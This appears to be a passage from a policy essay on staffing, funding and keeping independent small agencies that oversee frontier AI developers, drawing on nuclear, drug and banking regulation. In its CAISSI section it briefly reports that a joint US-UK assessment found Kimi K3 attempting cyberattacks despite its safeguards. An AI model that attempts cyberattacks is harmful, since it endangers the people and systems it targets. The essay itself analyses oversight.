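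Sharing would also give more people access to companies' secrets, and a leak in one state could make developers more guarded with every state. If three offices each read the same report from the beginning, sharing wouldn't reduce anyone's workload. The states would save time only if they agreed on one state to lead on each developer and tell the others what it found.

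## How can a small agency hire experts and stay independent?

An agency needs technical staff to follow up an insider's tip, regrade a developer's test or repeat an auditor's work, but most people who can do this could earn far more at a developer. The money to hire them usually comes from politicians who can also dismiss the agency's head or stop it from publishing. An agency that solves only the hiring problem or only the independence problem may not keep what it gained, since even a well-paid researcher has little reason to stay if the agency can't publish the results.

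### Why Brussels hired slowly and London hired faster

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office was advertising jobs that paid the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax. Technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million, as Transformer points out, and rigid EU pay scales leave little room to improve an offer. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could consider only EU citizens and faced unwritten pressure to balance nationalities. At least two of its staff left for the British institute that year.

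The rules were much the same in July 2026, when the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs, to be filled during 2027 if the budget allowed. Candidates had to be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test. Contracts start at one year and can last at most six, so even if everyone stayed the full term, the office would lose six or seven of the 40 each year on average. American nuclear inspectors also have to leave a plant after seven years, but they take what they learned to another plant.

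The British institute's candidates were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates government hiring, normally requires open competition, but from 2024 it let the institute appoint a small number of specialists for fixed periods without it. The jobs had to be of an agreed type, and candidates had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. The commission allowed more of these appointments as the institute reported how it was using them.

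| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay for specialists | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $195,000 |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Almost any nationality, for technical jobs |
| How it chooses | EU test, then interviews | One or two skills assessments and two to four interviews |

The AI Security Institute pays specialists more than the civil service scale by adding an allowance. At the top level, its *Expression of Interest* lists a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The allowance nearly doubles their pay without raising the scale for everyone else. The institute also sponsors visas for technical staff, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, so it can hire people from anywhere, including Europeans the EU would like to hire.

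Even £145,000 is a small fraction of what a developer might offer. Many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They get early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and a say in government policy. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become the institute's chief scientist, had assumed that most useful safety research happened inside companies, but in *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take". He also found that good results won the institute more freedom from government procedure, which suggests that a new agency should produce something impressive early.

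Irving left in 2026 for family reasons. Departures like his are normal, and a small agency has to plan for them. If the members of a four-person team stay three years on average, the team loses someone every nine months. It needs thorough notes, and newcomers should overlap with the people they replace.

Pay may not be the only obstacle for a regulator that wants to copy the British institute's approach to hiring. The institute offers research work, while an enforcement office needs people who will spend months on a case file and then defend it in court. To recruit them, the AI Office could emphasize its legal power to make a company fix a problem, which the institute lacks.

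### Charging the firms for their own supervision

Many regulators collect a levy from the firms they oversee. Fees cover about 85 percent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus just over $300 an hour for work such as inspections and licence reviews.

Frontier developers could easily afford the same. The 90 supervisors estimated earlier for six developers would cost each company $3.75 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion annually. New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state divide the cost of its oversight office among large frontier developers.

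The EU charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act, but it has no such charge for AI models. The platform fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a platform that makes no profit pays nothing. This formula would suit AI poorly because some of the largest developers lose money. A levy based on revenue or computing power would avoid the problem.

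American drug reviews provide the best evidence of what fees can achieve. Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA when they apply for approval of a new drug, and the agency has promised to meet deadlines in return. Congress also required the FDA to keep spending public money on drug reviews, so that fees would add to that money instead of replacing it. The review staff, about 1,300 in 1992, roughly doubled over the next dozen years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

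Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that extra staff shortened reviews whether companies or taxpayers paid for the staff. This is encouraging for agencies that can get money from either source.

Researchers disagree about whether the faster reviews harmed patients. GAO found that 3.1 percent of drugs approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after it, a difference too small to prove much. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs the FDA reviewed faster had more reports of serious side effects. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. Together, the studies suggest that patients gained overall but that faster reviews harmed some of them.

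The greater risk probably comes from the deadlines that companies bargained for. The fee law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next version with the industry, which pays for about two thirds of the agency's work on drugs. A permanent law should set an AI agency's levy without attaching any promises to developers.

A levy can also make an agency dependent on its largest payer. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Lenders could switch regulators by changing their type of charter, so the office had a reason to please them. If six AI developers paid equal shares, each would supply 17 percent. The agency can remove most of this danger by fixing its total budget first and dividing it among whichever firms remain, so its income does not fall when one leaves.

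### How Fannie Mae fought its regulator's budget

By 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of American home loans. From 1992 they answered to a small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). They paid for it through a levy, but unlike bank regulators, which could set and spend their own fees, OFHEO needed Congress to approve the amount every year.

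OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had a budget of about $30 million in 2003. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that the two companies spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, an average of over $16 million a year. They lobbied in part to keep the regulator weak.

While the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts in 2004, the housing department's internal watchdog opened an inquiry into OFHEO, and a Senate subcommittee voted to withhold $10 million from the agency's budget until it had a new director. OFHEO reported in 2006 that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked to bring about the inquiry. By then the SEC had confirmed that the accounts broke the rules, and Fannie Mae agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. So even a weak agency could win a case if it could prove the facts and a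 stronger agency backed it.

In July 2008, Congress replaced OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with an agency that can spend its levy without an annual vote. Less than six weeks later, the government had to take control of both companies, and it eventually put about $190 billion into them. A larger budget might not have prevented this, because the law set the companies' minimum capital very low and OFHEO could not simply raise it.

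A levy protects an agency from the firms' lobbyists only if legislators do not have to release the money each year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees still need Congress's approval, and New York's legislature must appropriate what its AI office spends. Legislators can also cut a separate source of income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and in 2025 Congress nearly halved the amount the bureau could take.

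Congress also cannot easily protect an agency's head from dismissal. The 2008 law allowed the president to dismiss the new housing regulator's director only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2021.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Lobbying is one cause. Another may be that officials hope for a job at a firm they supervise, though the evidence for this is mixed.

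David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators through their online CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector in periods of heavy enforcement. Banks seem to want people who understand difficult rules, which gives officials a reason to master those rules and perhaps to apply them strictly. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on accounting cases. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had, on average, obtained tougher results while at the SEC, though some groups showed signs of leniency.

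Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many American banks. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap seemed to reflect the states' concern for their local economies and, to some extent, their smaller resources. They found no sign that officials' hopes of getting a bank job explained the gap.

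Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. Examiners deal directly with possible employers and make many small judgements that nobody checks.

A bank examiner can find work at thousands of banks and law firms, but an expert on frontier models has about six obvious employers, all of which the agency would supervise. Because officials might favour a future employer, two should sign every important judgement, and a colleague from another team should repeat some of the assessments. A long ban on joining developers would be riskier, because it would discourage good candidates. The agency could instead pay departing staff to wait before joining a developer. If ten people a year left for developers, paying each of them for six months at an annual salary of £145,000 would cost £725,000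 a year.

Financial ties matter as well as jobs. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. According to The New York Times, the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from early 2023 could have grown to $22.5 million, before dilution from later share issues. Few officials could ignore a sum like that while judging the company's safety tests, so a ban on holding such shares is worthwhile even if the agency loses some candidates.

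Recusal may not satisfy the public. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, who had helped build the taskforce that became the institute, joined Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British research funding agency that buys Anthropic's services. A government department had reviewed the conflict and agreed safeguards, but within five days he announced his resignation from ARIA under pressure from members of Parliament. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody alleged that he had done anything improper.

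### CAISSI's turbulent year

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director of the American testing centre now called CAISSI, after four days. Officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. The Commerce Department said Fall was stepping down, but Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Britain filled the equivalent post in August with Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

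Burns's removal shows how hard it is to satisfy everyone about independence. An agency needs people who have worked at a frontier developer, but if that experience disqualifies them, the agency will have few good candidates left.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. Also in June, an executive order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The head of the National Security Agency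 decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

The halt was partial. In July the centre and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer released results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's AI plan had asked it to study.

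In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. By November two former officials were saying the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

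Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. ABC News reports that others argued closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

The hopeful reading has some support. In the administration's disputes over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre appears to have tested a model days before the government blocked access, but its results had little influence on the decision. Officials who work closer to the president might be listened to. But the money had not arrived by November, when the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years. A House committee had advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's authorised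 funding to $20 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

The critics' fear is harder to test, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials have softened a report they never see. Secrecy is justified for some results, such as instructions for breaking into a power grid. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, accepted the security concerns but still asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Congress could require the centre to publish a short summary of every assessment by a fixed date, and to explain any omissions confidentially to both parties' leaders. The White House could then use the findings but could not secretly suppress them.

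The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a fuller plan that covers both staff and money. The centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff, an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, special hiring powers, competitive pay and a five-year authorisation. Its director would also be the president's main adviser on AI risks, which would give the director influence without moving the staff. But a president who disliked the advice could dismiss the director.

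### What AI tools can add

An agency that cannot hire enough people may hope that AI will do some of the work. The most plausible use is reading documents. A model can compare a developer's quarterly reports, list the claims that have changed and find where an incident report contradicts an earlier safety framework. European bank supervisors already use software to search and sort their documents.

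Such tools make convincing mistakes. In 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, sometimes invented studies. Officials can control this risk by checking a random sample of a tool's summaries, as they would with a developer's test results.

The time saved may be modest. In the earlier example, six developers together sent 120 incident reports a year, and an official needed two days to check each one. If half a day of that is reading, and a tool cuts the reading time by four fifths, the agency saves 48 of 240 days a year. The rest of the work, such as questioning engineers and comparing logs, still needs a person.

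A tool that compares a developer's report with its logs is probably less useful for judging safety research. The developer may accurately describe a test that was too easy to expose the danger, and the tool would find nothing wrong.

A supervisor has to notice what a piece of research would fail to show. The inspectors at Davis-Besse and the SEC's examiners in the Madoff case needed this skill most. An agency could test whether an AI model has it by giving the model old reports whose flaws the agency's experts already know. Unless the model does well, the agency should use it to save its few experts time, and leave the verdict to them.

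The best models also come from the companies the agency supervises. A developer could learn how its own model evaluates safety reports and write its reports to suit the model. The agency could use a rival's model to read each filing, but unless the agency ran that model on its own computers, it would be sending one company's secrets to another. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would avoid that problem. It would be some months behind the frontier, but probably good enough for sorting and comparing documents.

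## Does evidence from older industries carry over to frontier AI?

Nearly all the evidence on thinly staffed agencies comes from other industries. How far it applies to frontier AI depends on how well researchers chose the comparisons and how frontier developers differ from nuclear operators, banks and drug manufacturers.

### Choosing the comparisons

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that earlier case studies for advanced AI mostly relied on researchers' intuition. They instead scored American federal agencies on five measures: the number of binding rules, the share of staff with doctorates, the size of fines on the largest companies, how often the rules mention assessing risk, and how often they mention assessing uncertainty.

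The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked first by a wide margin, followed by the Federal Reserve. The nuclear, drug and aviation regulators, which researchers had already studied for lessons about AI, all ranked in roughly the top 5 percent. This suggests that the researchers' intuition about which agencies to study was mostly sound.

The survey is less useful for finding agencies that do a lot with few people. It measures binding rules by counting words such as "shall" and "must", so an agency with a long rulebook scores well even if no one enforces it. By this count, the EPA had 4.8 million restrictions, eight times as many as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also tried to measure how much each agency's rules focus on rare catastrophes, which may matter most for AI. They discarded the results because their expert raters agreed on the search terms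 no more often than they would have by chance.

People's intuitions probably also rely too heavily on famous failures. Madoff's fraud, Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX all led to long official inquiries, while an inspection that prevents an accident leaves almost no record. Inquiries are good evidence of how oversight fails, but not of how often. The report on Madoff would read much the same whether the SEC missed half of all large frauds or one in a hundred. Studies that compare many firms, such as those of the Texas thrifts and the randomly inspected workplaces, avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight than inquiries into single disasters.

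### Few developers, but rapid change

The small number of developers is a small agency's main advantage. The FDA has more than 4,700 drug plants to inspect, while an AI agency may have six companies to oversee. But with so few companies, the agency will struggle to find out whether its work does any good. OSHA could compare thousands of workplaces, but differences among six developers could easily be due to chance.

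The speed of AI progress is probably the greatest disadvantage. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

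Public agencies work much more slowly. The US government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024 and aims to cut that to 80, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026). Investigations take even longer. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double every 3.6 months.

| Step | Time | Growth in task length meanwhile |
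|---|---|---|
| US federal hiring, target | 80 days | 1.7 times |
| US federal hiring, 2024 average | 101 days | 1.9 times |
| European Commission's TikTok Lite case | 105 days | 1.9 times |
| FTC's second Facebook investigation | 16 months | 22 times |
| European Commission's case against X | 24 months | About 100 times |

Some cases last far longer. One fraud case that the SEC brought in 2009 did not reach final judgment until fiscal year 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

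The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. Even a change that small would put growth over two years anywhere from about 70 to 170 times. The task lengths are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

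Doubling the length of tasks a model can complete also does not always reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

AI progress on ordinary work may be much slower than METR's trend in the length of tasks models can complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of that trend with data OpenAI and Google released about their own AI use. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal likewise reports that no model met METR's standard on work that depends on judgement.

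This is only partly reassuring for an agency, because dangerous cyber abilities may grow at close to METR's rate even if ability at ordinary office work does not. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Hacking is similar, because it is easy to check whether an attack got into a system.

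An agency may take so long to finish a case about one model that the model hardly matters by then. Rapid AI development is less of a problem for rules that don't depend on what a model can do, such as a duty to keep logs or answer questions truthfully.

### No agreed measure of a safe model

Nuclear inspectors know how many kilograms of plutonium to look for, and bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Under American law, a bank whose capital falls below set levels must submit a recovery plan and accept limits on its growth, and one that is nearly out of capital normally has to close within 90 days. These fixed triggers let supervisors act without first having to establish that the bank is in trouble.

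An AI agency has no such trigger. It can test for particular dangerous abilities, but harder tests are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to measure its difficulty would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, a tenth of the American testing centre's annual budget. If the tasks had to lengthen as fast as METR's trend, repeating the exercise a year later would cost about $10 million, the centre's whole budget.

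The lack of agreed measures for frontier AI hurts a small agency, though such measures protect less than they seem to. Silicon Valley Bank comfortably met its capital requirements at the end of 2022 and failed ten weeks later. Regulators of older industries also started without good measures. The American government licensed nuclear power plants from the 1950s, but the first thorough attempt to calculate the probability of a serious accident appeared only in 1975.

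### Danger before release

A drug that stays in the laboratory can't harm the public, so regulators can wait until a company wants to test it on people or sell it. But an AI model can cause damage while the company is still testing it, as happened at Hugging Face. A company may also use an unreleased model to build the next one, and outsiders may learn little about how well that works. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

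This also hurts a small agency, especially one whose powers begin at release. Better precedents may be sites where the work itself is dangerous, whether or not it yields a product for sale. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend further study of the Energy Department's safety rules for its own nuclear sites, including weapons facilities, and of the Defense Department's rules for contractors that hold classified information. The Defense Department's rules seem particularly relevant to protecting model weights.

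### Harm that nobody can undo

Most enforcement depends on a firm still being able to fix the problem. For example, a warning letter works because a factory can install a missing filter. But if someone steals a model's weights and copies them, no order to the developer will recover the copies.

Fines deter less when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, and hardly at all when nobody foresaw the accident. Flying became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash, but regulators lose the chance to improve by trial and error when the harm is irreversible. For such harms, a small agency therefore gains more from checking a few dangerous activities beforehand than from punishing firms afterwards.

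### Could thin oversight be worse than none?

An agency that checks very little may still convince people that someone is checking. Customers then take fewer precautions, investors ask fewer questions, and legislators move on to other problems. If so, a weak agency could leave the public less safe than having no agency.

According to the SEC's inspector general, when potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the agency had examined his business. The examinations had missed his fraud, and they helped him find new victims.

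Another SEC programme was even closer to the position of an AI agency. In 2004 the SEC began supervising America's five largest independent investment banks, which joined voluntarily. Joining satisfied a European rule that would otherwise have exposed them to supervision in Europe. The *New York Times* later reported that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which together had more than $4 trillion in assets. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had been sold in an emergency deal and Merrill Lynch had agreed to an emergency sale. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme, saying it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". The programme had removed much of the pressure for European supervision, although European supervisors might have done no better.

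False reassurance does more harm when people would otherwise take more precautions. Suppose customers' own checks would catch 30 percent of dangerous products, but trusting an agency makes them less careful, so they catch only 15 percent. If the agency independently catches 10 percent, together they catch only 23.5 percent, and the public is worse off. The agency would have to catch about 18 percent to make up for the lost caution.

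Customers of frontier AI developers have few precautions to drop when an agency starts overseeing those developers. They can test a released model, but they can't inspect the security around its weights or see how the company uses its unreleased models. A small agency that finds even a few problems in those areas is an improvement. The effect on legislators is more worrying, because they may cite a testing institute with no powers as a reason not to pass a law.

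### Small agencies that grew

The best reply to this objection is that a small agency can build the expertise and records that a larger one will need. Britain's Alkali Act of 1863 required chemical works to capture at least 95 percent of their hydrochloric acid gas. The chemist Robert Angus Smith enforced it with four sub-inspectors. They worked out how to measure the gas and published their findings. The law was due to expire after five years, but Parliament made it permanent in 1868 and extended it to many other chemical works in 1881.

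The FDA also gathered evidence before it had much power. From 1933 it exhibited dangerous products that the law did not let it stop. When a poisonous medicine began killing people in 1937, the agency sent almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered most of the supply. They could act only because the label was wrong, since the law did not require medicines to be safe. Congress added a safety requirement the following year, passing a bill that had been under debate for five years.

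These cases are famous successes, so they have the same selection bias as the famous failures. Many small agencies must have stayed small without anyone writing their history. Even so, the cases suggest when reassurance is most likely to be false. Smith had a clear limit and the legal power to check it, and the FDA was open about what it could not do. The SEC programme depended on banks that had volunteered. A British or American testing institute has powers closer to those of the SEC programme, though the British one has far more technical staff. If an institute publishes what it was unable to test, developers will find it harder to present its work as an approval.

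### What the alternatives would require

Some people conclude that AI needs a large licensing agency. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable systems. Licensing would deal directly with irreversible harm, because a company would have to make its case before going ahead. But it assumes that a government can hire many experts while developers are bidding for the same people, and that those experts can recognise a safe model. Supporters can answer that Frances Kelsey had no test for birth defects when she held back thalidomide, and only had to see that the company's evidence was inadequate. However, an agency that applied this standard to AI might have to refuse every model.

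Liability seems to need far fewer officials, because victims and their lawyers bring many of the cases. California's vetoed SB 1047, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue for damages. Insurers could then inspect developers before covering them, much as American insurers have done with boilers since the 1860s. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate the risk, but nuclear accidents were too rare, and in 1957 Congress had to limit the industry's liability because private insurers would not cover a major one. Catastrophes from AI would be at least as hard to price. Courts would also need evidence of what went wrong, so someone would still have to make developers keep it.

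Others would rely mainly on public transparency. Naam calls it the most basic safety policy and wants developers to compete to publish more about what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should, at least for now, mainly reduce uncertainty about the risks. This approach assumes that researchers, journalists and customers will study what companies publish, and that a small agency can check whether it is true. Transparency works less well for information that would help a hacker or a competitor, which may be the information an overseer most needs.

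Supporters of light oversight argue that early rules would slow useful work and might aim at the wrong risks. They assume that the agency will remain too inexpert to do much good and that existing law can deal with most harms. Commercial spaceflight offers a precedent. Since 2004, to give the industry time to learn, Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft. The FAA still licenses launches to protect everyone else. But spacecraft passengers must accept the risk in writing, while people harmed by an AI system may never have agreed to any risk.

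Some who favour lighter rules would regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that this can be just as burdensome, because the costs fall on everyone who uses the models. A small agency would also lose its main advantage, because it would have to watch thousands of businesses instead of about six developers.
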